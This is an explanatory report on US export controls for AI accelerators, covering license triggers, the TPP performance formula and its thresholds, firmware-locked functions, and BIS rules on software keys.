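# Export controls on AI accelerators whose capability depends on software and downstream use

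## How US chip export controls work and why later changes matter

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI accelerators, which are chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, mainly to keep China from getting the most capable ones. The rules mostly apply when a chip ships and depend on its characteristics at that time. But what a chip can do and who uses it can change later. Its owner can load better software, connect it to thousands of other chips, or rent it over a network to a customer abroad. In some products the maker can also unlock a function already built into the chip. US law has several ways to regulate these later changes, and they work much better for some changes than for others.

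### The chip and its software

Most AI accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw video-game images. Drawing an image and running an AI model both mainly involve multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. A GPU does this with thousands of small arithmetic units working at once, supplied with data by fast memory nearby, and high-speed links let many GPUs share one job. AI models need a lot of this arithmetic. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that during training, developers feed a model large amounts of data while algorithms adjust its "weights", the numerical parameters that determine its output.

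Several layers of software sit between the chip and a working model. Firmware, stored on the device, starts the chip, sets its speed and power limits, and can control which of its parts are available. A driver on the host computer sends work to the chip. A compiler translates a programmer's code into the chip's own instructions and schedules the arithmetic and data movement. The model software runs on top of these layers and sets details such as how many bits represent each number.

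Firmware can change what the chip is able to do, while the other software layers mostly change how much of that ability gets used. If a chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second at its peak and a program keeps it busy 30 percent of the time, the user gets 300 trillion. A better compiler that raises the share to 45 percent gives the user 450 trillion without changing the chip's peak.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

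The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), now authorized by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS gives each entry on its list of controlled items an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS decides applications under an announced policy, which may be a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review. It also publishes license exceptions that allow some shipments without an application.

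In Part 734 of the EAR, BIS defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which covers sending files as well as shipping hardware. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within a single foreign country, and it can occur even if the chip never moves. Most of the EAR's control over what happens after delivery comes from this last category.

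### Three triggers for a license

An exporter may need a license solely because of what the item is, who will receive it, or what it will be used for.

The item trigger is the most mechanical. The exporter compares the product's technical characteristics with the control list, finds its ECCN, and checks whether items with that ECCN need a license for the destination country. For example, a 3A090 chip going to China requires a license.

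The recipient trigger depends on who the buyer is. BIS's main instrument here is the Entity List, a register of companies, institutions and people that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Because the list covers only those it names, an unlisted subsidiary can sometimes buy what its parent cannot. BIS wrote a rule in September 2025 to cover any firm that listed entities own by half or more, but has suspended it until January 10, 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). Advanced chips are also subject to a broader test based on where the buyer is headquartered. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send these chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China), wherever the company takes delivery,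 according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). This test combines two triggers, the buyer and the item, since it applies only to buyers of listed chips.

The use trigger depends on what the item will be used for. It began with weapons of mass destruction, where almost any item can need a license if it will help build one. In October 2022 BIS extended it to advanced chipmaking in China. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this a major change of policy. Use controls usually depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. This makes them flexible, but an exporter's knowledge is hard to prove. The item trigger is easy to check but does not take the customer's intentions into account.

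### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators, has its chips made in Taiwan by TSMC, so many of them could reach foreign buyers without entering the United States. Two rules can still bring foreign-made goods under the EAR. The foreign direct product rule covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant or equipment that is itself such a product. This rule applies very widely because chip factories everywhere depend on US tools and design software. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is covered if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, typically 10 or 25 percent depending on the case. For example, a $200,000 machine with $30,000 of controlled US parts has 15 percent US content, so it would be covered at a 10 percent limit but not at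 a 25 percent limit. BIS has set the limit at zero for some goods. Neither rule by itself makes a license necessary, and the three triggers determine whether a covered product needs one.

Allied governments have narrower export control powers than the United States. CSIS finds that they can generally put chips and chipmaking equipment on their own control lists, and some have done so. The Netherlands did it in 2023 under an article of the EU's dual-use regulation that allows national controls for public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. But no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU and its members have no end-user list and must use sanctions instead, while Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can restrict named recipients, but on narrower grounds than the United States can. Allied controls on end use cover only weapons of mass destruction and military applications,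 with the EU a possible exception. China's powers are the closest match to those of the United States, and now include extraterritorial controls and its own version of the Entity List. According to the Congressional Research Service, Japan and the Netherlands generally require no second license when a buyer reexports a controlled item. So US law is usually the only export control law with much reach over an accelerator that changes after its first sale.

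### From October 2022 to November 2026

BIS has rewritten the chip rules nearly every year, often in response to what companies did with the previous version.

- October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put advanced AI chips and the computers containing them on the control list, and expanded controls on items for supercomputers and chip factories. Nvidia then made versions of its controlled chips for China with slower links between chips, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600.
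- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical test so that it caught those versions too, and added the license requirement based on a buyer's headquarters. BIS had concluded that the slower chips were nearly as good for training AI models.
- December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened the reach of US law over foreign-made chips and equipment, controlled high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators depend on, and addressed software keys.
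- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of some AI models.
- May 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* records, would tell its enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime.
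- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China, among them Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register text look past the sale: the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.
- November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, required licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and created a control on data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" where its earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".

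The Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these. It nominally required a license to send advanced chips to anyone, anywhere, but in practice it sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners were exempt, most other countries were subject to caps on total computing power and a program for approving data centers in advance, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, while models with published weights were exempt. BIS reasoned that a model's design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but its weights are expensive to train, so someone who obtains them gets much of the benefit of a large cluster without owning one.

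The rule stayed on the books for eighteen months but was not enforced. The law firm Pillsbury said this left companies to make risk-based decisions about compliance, and in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release announcing the pause legally counted as a rule. Some exporters also wondered whether the pause had ended the older headquarters test. BIS said in guidance of May 31, 2026 that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the test still applies because it predates the Diffusion Rule.

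Experts and officials disagree about what the US lost by abandoning the Diffusion Rule. BIS argued that the rule stifled innovation and burdened companies, and several governments resented being placed in its middle tier. Some former US officials reply that it would have made BIS examine the likely users of chips bound for Southeast Asia before the chips left. The Congressional Research Service takes a similar view, describing a shift from advance licensing to more reactive enforcement. The November 2026 rule partly returns to the Diffusion Rule's approach. It drops 4E091 and the tiers, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that it keeps the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

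### One chip, four changes

A US designer could deliberately keep an accelerator below the performance levels in 3A090 and sell 20,000 units to a data-center operator in Malaysia. A 3A090 chip would now need a license to go there, but this one falls outside the entry. If the operator is not on any list, has no Chinese parent, and plans to serve local banks, no trigger applies and the chips can ship without a license.

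Six months later, the designer sends a key that switches on arithmetic units that were built into the chip but disabled. With those units running, the chip performs well enough to fall under 3A090. It is not obvious how the item trigger should apply here. The chip could count as a 3A090 chip from the start, because the hardware was always there, or only from the day it was unlocked. The key itself could also be treated as the thing to control.

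Next the operator installs a new compiler, and its customers' models run twice as fast. This too tests the item trigger, with a different result. The control list relies on total processing performance, a measure built on the chip's peak rate of operation, and the compiler has left the peak alone. The chip has become twice as useful to the customer while its classification stays where it was. (The compiler is an item in its own right, so sending it abroad raises a separate question.)

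Then the operator links all 20,000 chips into one cluster that can train a large model. Each chip is the same as before, so testing them individually would give the same results. But together they now serve a different purpose, which has to be assessed under the use trigger.

Finally, the operator rents the cluster to a Beijing company. The recipient trigger would have stopped a sale to that company, but it is hard to apply to a rental because the chips stay in Malaysia and keep the same owner. For years BIS did not treat such a rental as an export. An advisory opinion of January 2009 held that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore remotely use chips that they could not buy.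 McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes the November 2026 rule as closing this gap. The new control works through the use trigger, and it covers a data center that changes its customers after the chips arrive. But it applies only to chips and computers under 3A090, 4A090 and a few related entries, so whether the Malaysian operator needs a license for its Beijing customer depends on whether the unlocked chip counts as a 3A090 chip.

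## How the rules measure a chip's performance

Whether the unlocked chip in Malaysia counts as a 3A090 chip depends on how BIS measures performance. BIS has a fairly exact formula, but it has not clearly said whether to count performance that is present in the chip but not yet switched on.

### The formula

Engineers call the basic step of AI arithmetic, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a multiply-accumulate. The text of 3A090 in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) builds total processing performance (TPP) on it:

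TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions, that the chip could theoretically perform each second. The formula doubles it because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A data sheet's figure in TOPS or FLOPS (trillions of operations a second, on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part) therefore already equals 2 × MacTOPS, and an exporter can multiply it by the number of bits in each number. A chip advertised at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one advertised at 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Many chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length puts the different formats on roughly the same scale.

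BIS's technical notes settle several points that exporters could otherwise dispute. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the exporter uses the highest. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. The peak rate is the "maximum value theoretically possible", which BIS assumes to be the highest figure in the manufacturer's literature.

Many AI models contain a lot of zeros, a property called sparsity. Some chips can skip the zeros when they occur in a regular pattern, which lets the manufacturer advertise double the speed. Under the notes, BIS counts only the dense rate, which is the speed without skipping. Nvidia's H100 data sheet gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, so BIS counts half that.

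In the original version of the entry, BIS (2022) based the bit length on the longest input or output of an operation. Chips often multiply 8-bit numbers and add the products into a 32-bit total, so on a literal reading such a chip could have scored four times too high. The current version uses only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's "applicable" silicon. Applicable silicon means logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute) made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that modern factories use. BIS explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) that the whole logic die counts, including any memory built into it, and that every die in a stack of logic dies counts. Separate high-bandwidth memory does not count.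 Dies made with older planar transistors do not count either, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap older silicon.

The thresholds create two classes of controlled processor:

- 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

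(A third paragraph, 3A090.c, controls high-bandwidth memory by a separate measure.) BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule mentions no change to these thresholds.

Data-center chips in 3A090.b are eligible for License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), but those in 3A090.a are not. To use the exception for China, an exporter must first notify BIS, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a license (BIS, 2023).

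The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit with many small chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the US industry's trade group, objected that it saw no security reason to deny the exception to a chip with a TPP below 4,800 merely because it was dense. But BIS was worried about substitutions such as using about eight of Nvidia's small L4 data-center chips in place of one H100. Their combined TPP is about the same, though it doesn't measure how well the eight would work together.

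### The formula applied to real chips

The table shows the calculation for six Nvidia chips. The rates for the A100 and H100 come from Nvidia's data sheets, and those for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, are the widely reported specifications. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the calculation for the L4 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The rate for the RTX 4090D, the China version of that card, is an estimate scaled down from the RTX 4090's rate. It uses the general computing speeds in Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D*, which are 82.6 trillion operations a second for the RTX 4090 and 73.5 trillion for the RTX 4090D.

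| Chip | Dense 8-bit rate (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 (SXM version) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside |
| L4 | 242 | 1,936 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 660 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090D | about 587 | about 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside, as a gaming card |

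PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* confirms that the RTX 4090D falls below the TPP limit of 4,800. Doubling the advertised rate a second time is an easy mistake, and it would give the chip a TPP of about 9,400 and make it look controlled.

Several of these chips sit close to a threshold. The A100 is 4 percent over 4,800, and the RTX 4090D is about 2 percent under it. The H20 is 1.3 percent under 2,400, the point where 3A090.b would cover it, and its density is about 9 percent below the other relevant limit of 3.2. Nvidia builds the H20 on the same die design as the H100, but with about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance. Because the formula is so clear, a company can work out which chips need a license and exactly how good a chip it can sell without one.

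The H20 also shows an oddity in the density test, which divides TPP by the area of the whole die, including any part that isn't working. If BIS leaves disabled circuits out of TPP, then disabling part of a large die lowers both the chip's TPP and its performance density, and the unused silicon helps it pass.

### "Programmable to have"

The October 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, not counting traffic to ordinary working memory. For the second condition, BIS included chips that "have or are programmable to have" such a rate.

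Suppose a company ships a chip with its links set to 400 gigabytes a second, but new firmware could raise them to 600. A test of the chip as shipped would measure 400, which is below the limit. But the 2022 wording also covered chips that could be programmed to have the higher rate, so this chip was already controlled when it left the factory, and the exporter could not avoid the rule by sending the firmware later. If the company had instead removed or permanently disabled some of the links, so that no programming could restore them, the rule would not have covered the chip.

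The phrase may have been written for field-programmable chips, which the entry also covers. Customers configure the circuits of these chips after buying them, so testing them as they leave the factory would not mean much. One commenter complained to BIS that such chips have no inherent communication or calculation capability, and asked how to score them. Still, BIS did not limit the wording to field-programmable chips.

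BIS also did not specify who had to be able to program the chip. A customer might be unable to change a setting that the manufacturer could easily change with a private key. That chip is still programmable in the ordinary sense, but a seller could argue that the word refers to what the buyer can do. The main text also conflicted somewhat with the technical notes, in which BIS assumed that a chip's transfer rate was the highest one in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. A faster setting that nobody advertised would satisfy the main text but not appear in the brochure.

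Nvidia responded by making two chips for China with slower links, the A800 and the H800. They kept the A100's and H100's speed at AI arithmetic, so they stayed over 4,800, but their links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. This was a larger cut for the H800, because the H100's links run at 900. Even counting its ordinary connection to the host computer, about 64 gigabytes a second, the A800 was well below the limit on transfer speed.

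Little has been published about how Nvidia limited the links. The A100 has twelve links of 50 gigabytes a second each and the H100 has eighteen, so either chip would get 400 gigabytes a second from eight working links. That suggests Nvidia turned some links off and left the others at full speed, but it doesn't show whether a fuse, a firmware setting or something else kept them off. The method mattered legally. Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit, and it would hardly have needed to say so if BIS looked only at the shipped setting.

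A year later BIS removed the transfer rate criterion from 3A090. The A800 has the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, so it now exceeded the threshold regardless of its transfer rate. TechSpot reported that an Nvidia investor filing listed the A800 and H800 among the affected products, along with the A100, H100 and L40S.

BIS never gave a separate reason for dropping the transfer-rate test. In one reply to a commenter it wrote that it "retains this parameter", though the new entry doesn't include a transfer rate. Its general reasons are clear enough, since commenters had told it that the calculations were confusing, and it had concluded that chips with slower links trained AI models nearly as well. Each A800, for example, was as fast as an A100, though buyers lost some efficiency when connecting many of them.

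The change closed one gap but made the entry weaker against reprogramming. When BIS deleted the transfer-rate test, it also deleted the 2022 phrase, which was the entry's only explicit language about what a chip could do after reprogramming. BIS did not write an equivalent for TPP.

### Chips "designed or marketed" for data centers

The lower thresholds could also cover gaming cards, which do the same kind of arithmetic as AI accelerators. BIS expected more ordinary cards to exceed the thresholds as they improved, so in Note 2 to 3A090 it excluded any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

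A chip must meet both conditions to get the exclusion. The RTX 4090 does not qualify, because its TPP is 5,280 and the exclusion is unavailable to any chip above 4,800. This confused people at first, and TechSpot guessed in October 2023 that the card had escaped the controls because it is mainly a gaming card. Being a gaming card still helps a little, because such a chip can use License Exception NAC. The RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700, gets the full exclusion.

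The RTX 4090D avoids 3A090.a only because of the exclusion for chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. Its performance density of 7.7 is well above the 5.92 threshold, and its TPP is well above 1,600. Nvidia uses its AD104 die in both the L4, a data-center product, and the RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card. The L4 is controlled, but the RTX 4070 Ti is excluded even though it is faster.

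The classification of a chip in this range depends partly on what its seller does. "Designed" refers at least partly to the object. A card with a large fan and a display output is plainly meant for a desktop computer, while one built to be cooled by a server rack's airflow is not. "Marketed" refers to the seller's words and choice of customers. A company can turn an uncontrolled chip into a controlled one by putting it in a server brochure, even if the hardware stays the same.

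When an exporter files a notification under License Exception NAC, BIS asks for the chip's TPP and density, the parties, the quantity and value, and the expected use. It also asks for a data sheet or other document showing how the company designed and marketed the chip, particularly whether it is for data centers or consumers. These requests are sensible, but the seller writes most of this material, and a company that knows the test can word it with the test in mind.

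Buyers can use a card in ways its maker does not advertise. A firm in China, for example, can put a few hundred RTX 4090Ds into racks and run AI models on them. Note 2 does not make clear whether such use matters, or whose marketing counts when a server builder or distributor advertises a card for a use that Nvidia never mentions. The most natural reading is that the item test depends on the seller's product line, while the use controls cover the buyer's plans. A manufacturer would have a much weaker case if it knew that most of its "gaming" cards were going into server rooms and designed the next model with those customers in mind.

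BIS asked for help in making the test more specific. The Semiconductor Industry Association suggested defining a data center as a facility that gives shared access to applications and data through "a complex network, compute, and storage infrastructure". That would separate large shared facilities from the many smaller places where AI runs, though a company's own server room might or might not qualify, depending on what "shared" means. The association also wanted a mass-market exclusion, modeled on an existing rule for software, for chips that anyone can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier. This would probably exempt the RTX 4090 from 3A090 entirely, since shops sell it over the counter. The seller's conduct would still matter, but BIS would look at its sales channels instead of its advertising, and sales channels are harder to fake.

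BIS no longer relies on the customer's description when a chip factory or packaging company ships an advanced logic chip. It presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centers. A data sheet from a BIS-approved designer can rebut this presumption. Otherwise, the 2025 text let a factory, or a packager on BIS's approved list, rebut it by attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. Transistor count is a crude measure of speed, but advertising and firmware updates can't change it. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrows these ways of rebutting the presumption for designers without approved or authorized status.

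### Performance that firmware has switched off

Neither the notes to 3A090 nor BIS's December 2023 guidance on them explains how to count performance that firmware has disabled. The Malaysian example depends entirely on this question, and the text supports two answers.

BIS tells exporters to use the maximum rate "theoretically possible". Arithmetic units on the die that need only a key could theoretically run, so on this reading the chip was a 3A090 chip from the day it shipped. But in the next sentence BIS assumes that the peak is the highest figure the manufacturer claims. If the manufacturer gives figures only for the locked configuration, the chip was outside the entry at least until someone unlocked it. The 2022 notes supported the first reading slightly more, because they referred to the maximum "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously", a phrase the current notes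 omit.

The treatment of the H20 is some evidence that disabled circuits don't count toward TPP. If everything on its H100 die counted, the H20 would have had a TPP near 15,800 and 3A090 would have covered it from the start. The Washington think tank IFP reports that when the US government eventually objected to H20 exports, it did so under its supercomputer restrictions, which control use, and not because the chip exceeded the thresholds. But this probably only shows how BIS treats circuits that nobody can turn back on. There is much less reason to ignore a unit that a firmware update could enable, even though it may look the same on a data sheet as one disabled by a blown fuse.

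In January 2026, BIS took a small step toward addressing this problem when it set conditions for licensing certain chips to China. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth and link speed are no higher than the application states. The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. However, a lab that simply runs the chip will measure the locked speed, and these conditions apply only to chips already going through licensing. The Malaysian chip shipped without a license, so no lab would have tested it.

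A designer in this position could ask BIS for a formal classification before shipping, and would be wise to mention the disabled units in the request. BIS's separate rules and guidance on keys that unlock functions may control the key even if the chip itself could be exported freely.

### Four ways to measure a chip

BIS could have built the control on other measures, and each of them handles later changes differently.

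The simplest measure is performance as shipped. A laboratory can check it, and the exporter knows it on the day of export. It also treats buyers fairly in one sense, because nobody needs a license for speed they are not getting. But it is very easy to evade. A company could ship the chip at a TPP of 4,700, wait a month, and send firmware that raises it to 9,000. The measure works only if a separate rule covers the firmware or the chip's performance limit is permanent.

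A measure of peak hardware performance would count every circuit on the die, including disabled ones. Firmware cannot change that total, so the delayed-update trick would fail. But chipmakers routinely disable both working and defective circuits. Large dies nearly always have some defects, and a company can sell more of them if it turns off the bad parts. The RTX 4090's full die has 144 clusters of processing cores, but the card uses only 128 of them, and the RTX 4090D uses 114. With all 144 running at the same speed, the TPP would be about 5,940, so a strict hardware test would score both cards above anything either can do. The H20 would count as an H100 or better. Such a test would overreach considerably. It would also make compliance harder for honest exporters, because a distributor can read a data sheet but cannot know how many disabled circuits a chip contains.

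A third option is to measure the performance a chip can reach with available software. This is the most natural measure for arithmetic units behind a firmware lock, and "programmable to have" was an early version of it. It would count units that can be unlocked but not those that are fused off. But "available" is hard to define. If it means software that exists on the day of export, the manufacturer can avoid the control by finishing the update the day after. If it means any software that someone might one day write, an outsider who breaks the lock three years later changes the chip's classification, and the exporter could not have known. It would make more sense to ask what the manufacturer, or anyone to whom it has given the means, can enable without altering the hardware. Most manufacturers can answer that about their own products. A distributor would have to rely on the manufacturer's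 statement, as it already does for TPP.

Measured performance on a workload, such as the time a chip takes to train a particular model, comes closest to what the government cares about. It would reflect factors that TPP misses, such as memory speed. The H20 does far less arithmetic per second than the H100 but has somewhat faster memory, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers. That is one reason IFP has called for stronger controls on inference chips. The January 2026 licensing policy limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

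A workload test would work poorly as a legal threshold because the result depends on the model, the compiler, the number format and how much effort the engineers put in. A chip could pass in March and fail in September because someone else published better code. That would be overreach, since the seller did nothing. A seller could also cheat by submitting the chip with badly tuned software and improving it after approval. BIS could fix the test program and the date, but then it would be measuring performance on an increasingly outdated program. A workload test seems better suited to setting thresholds than to classifying individual shipments.

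The present rule is closest to performance as shipped, using the manufacturer's claimed peak instead of a measurement. This makes it predictable, and a new compiler does not reclassify millions of chips overnight. Its weak point is the firmware lock, which BIS could address without counting permanently disabled circuits. It could apply the old phrase to TPP, so that 3A090 covers a chip that has or is programmable to have the controlled performance, and exclude any performance that the manufacturer can show it has permanently disabled. The classification of the H20 and the RTX 4090D would not change, provided Nvidia's cuts are permanent, but the Malaysian chip would have needed a license before it left.

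## Locked functions, software keys and software installed later

The 20,000 chips in the Malaysian example are already abroad when the designer sends its key. The key is the last thing the operator needs from the designer, so controlling it is BIS's best remaining chance to review the deal. BIS wrote its first explicit rule on software keys in December 2024, but the rule covers only keys that let a customer use a product. It doesn't cover keys that add functions to a product that already works, such as the one in this example.

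### Hardware sold with functions switched off

Companies often sell hardware with some functions locked. It can be cheaper to make one chip and charge more to customers who want all of its functions than to make several different chips. With its 2023 Xeon server processors, Intel introduced a program called On Demand, which let customers pay, even after installing the servers, to activate circuits already on the chip for encrypting, compressing and moving data. The program's Linux driver stores a certificate on the processor, which then uses it to check that an activation file is genuine.

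In early 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half, while games still ran at full speed. The limiter failed within weeks, and locks on other companies' products have failed too. These failures matter legally because a government that treats a locked function as absent relies on the lock holding.

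### Keys that let a customer use a product

Until December 2024, the EAR's rule on keys, § 734.19, dealt only with "access information", such as a password that opens encrypted software or technical data. Under that older text, which BIS's *Transfer of access information* (2016) reproduces, the sender needs authorization if it knows the password will give someone software or technology without a required license.

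BIS added paragraph (b), on software keys, in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The paragraph covers any key that lets someone use software or hardware, or that renews an existing right to use it. A key has the same classification as the software or hardware it unlocks. If a company would need a license to send a customer the product, it needs one to send the key. Paragraph (b) adds no separate test of what the sender knows.

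BIS's guidance on how to classify a key is slightly inconsistent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of access information and export, reexport, and transfer (in-country)* (2024) gives a key the same ECCN as the hardware it opens. In the explanation published with the rule, BIS instead puts a hardware key in the matching software entry, so a key for hardware in 5A992 falls under 5D992. (In an ECCN, the letter A means equipment and D means software.) This approach works less well for AI chips, because there is no 3D090 to match 3A090. The inconsistency probably affects the paperwork more than the outcome, because the key needs the same level of authorization as the hardware either way.

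The rule has the most effect on renewals. Suppose a Chinese company buys chip-design software in January with a one-year key, and the supplier needs no export license. In June BIS adds the company to the Entity List. The software already on the company's computers works until the following January, but the supplier now needs an export license to send the next key. BIS states that this requirement applies even though the customer has had access before. If the customer had bought a permanent key, the listing would have come too late to affect its use of the software, because the supplier would have had no more keys to send.

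The strength of a control on software keys depends largely on how the supplier charges. Chip-design software often comes with a key that expires, and BIS named these design tools as a reason for the rule. AI accelerators usually work for as long as the hardware lasts. Nvidia sells some of its data-center software by annual subscription for each GPU, so a later listing could cut a customer off from that software, but the chips would still run other programs. An accelerator that needed a new key every year would give BIS much more control over chips already abroad.

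A license for the product normally covers its key too. According to BIS, the license continues to authorize access until it expires, unless BIS excluded the key or asked for a separate license. The license does not cover upgrades, so a company licensed to ship a chip with a TPP of 5,000 probably could not use that license to send a key that raises the TPP to 9,000.

BIS called this a clarification and required companies to comply on December 2, 2024, the day the rule took effect, though it gave them until the end of the month for many other parts of the rule. That label suggests BIS thought these keys already needed authorization, which could be a problem for any company that had been sending renewals automatically. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advised companies to check their controls on keys as well as on the software itself. It thought the change was especially important for Russia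 and Belarus, where many types of software need a license, including some EAR99 software (EAR99 covers items subject to the EAR but not specifically listed on the control list).

### Keys for dormant functions

BIS calls a locked function "dormant functionality", and Note 2 to paragraph (b) excludes keys for such functions from the paragraph. The note adds only that changing or adding features may affect the product's classification.

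BIS said it meant a product that is "already activated and useable", whose owner wants to buy more features. Oscilloscope makers, for example, sell license keys that increase the bandwidth of instruments customers already own. BIS recognized that an extra feature can make an uncontrolled product controlled, or move a product from a light control to a heavier one. BIS created an entry for very high-speed oscilloscopes in the Federal Register (2014) because engineers use them to develop and test military radars. A bandwidth upgrade could therefore bring an oscilloscope under that entry, though most upgrades are far below that level.

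BIS said that it already had policies for these cases, which varied by product category, and that the new rule was not meant to affect them. It did not list the policies. For encryption products, BIS considers how secure the lock is. For thermal cameras, which fall under 6A003, one exemption covers night-vision cameras built into ordinary cars if, among other conditions, a mechanism stops the camera working once someone removes it from the car. BIS does not appear to have published such a policy for AI chips.

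The line between the two kinds of key can also be artificial. Suppose a designer makes two versions of one accelerator. Version A will not start without a key. Version B starts at half speed and needs a key to reach full speed. The silicon and final performance are the same, but paragraph (b) covers the key for version A, while the key for version B falls under Note 2 and whatever policy BIS applies to chips. A designer that wants to avoid paragraph (b) would choose version B.

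BIS seems to have known that the rule was incomplete. It asked for comments by January 31, 2025 on how its treatment of software keys should relate to keys for dormant functions, and on whether it should regulate other kinds of keys and access controls. It does not appear to have answered these questions since. Paragraph (b) and its note were unchanged in the spring of 2025. When BIS revised its chip licensing policy in January 2026, it amended parts 742, 744 and 748 of the EAR but not part 734, which contains § 734.19.

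### How BIS treats locked encryption

The most developed policy on locked functions concerns encryption. BIS controls many products that can encrypt data, with hardware mainly under 5A002. Manufacturers have long sold network equipment with its encryption switched off until the customer buys a license. The relevant concept, "cryptographic activation", dates from 2010.

BIS's *Cryptographic Activation* defines cryptographic activation as a technique that specifically enables a product's encryption through a mechanism the manufacturer has implemented. The mechanism must be "uniquely bound" either to a single unit of the product or to one customer, who may use it for several units. A license key based on a serial number or a digitally signed certificate can qualify.

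How BIS treats the product depends on the lock:

- If the encryption works without a key, or the customer has already activated it, BIS can control the product as encryption.
- If the encryption needs a key and the lock is secure, BIS does not control the product under 5A002.a until someone activates it.
- If the encryption needs a key but the lock is insecure, BIS controls the product from the start, as though the lock were absent.

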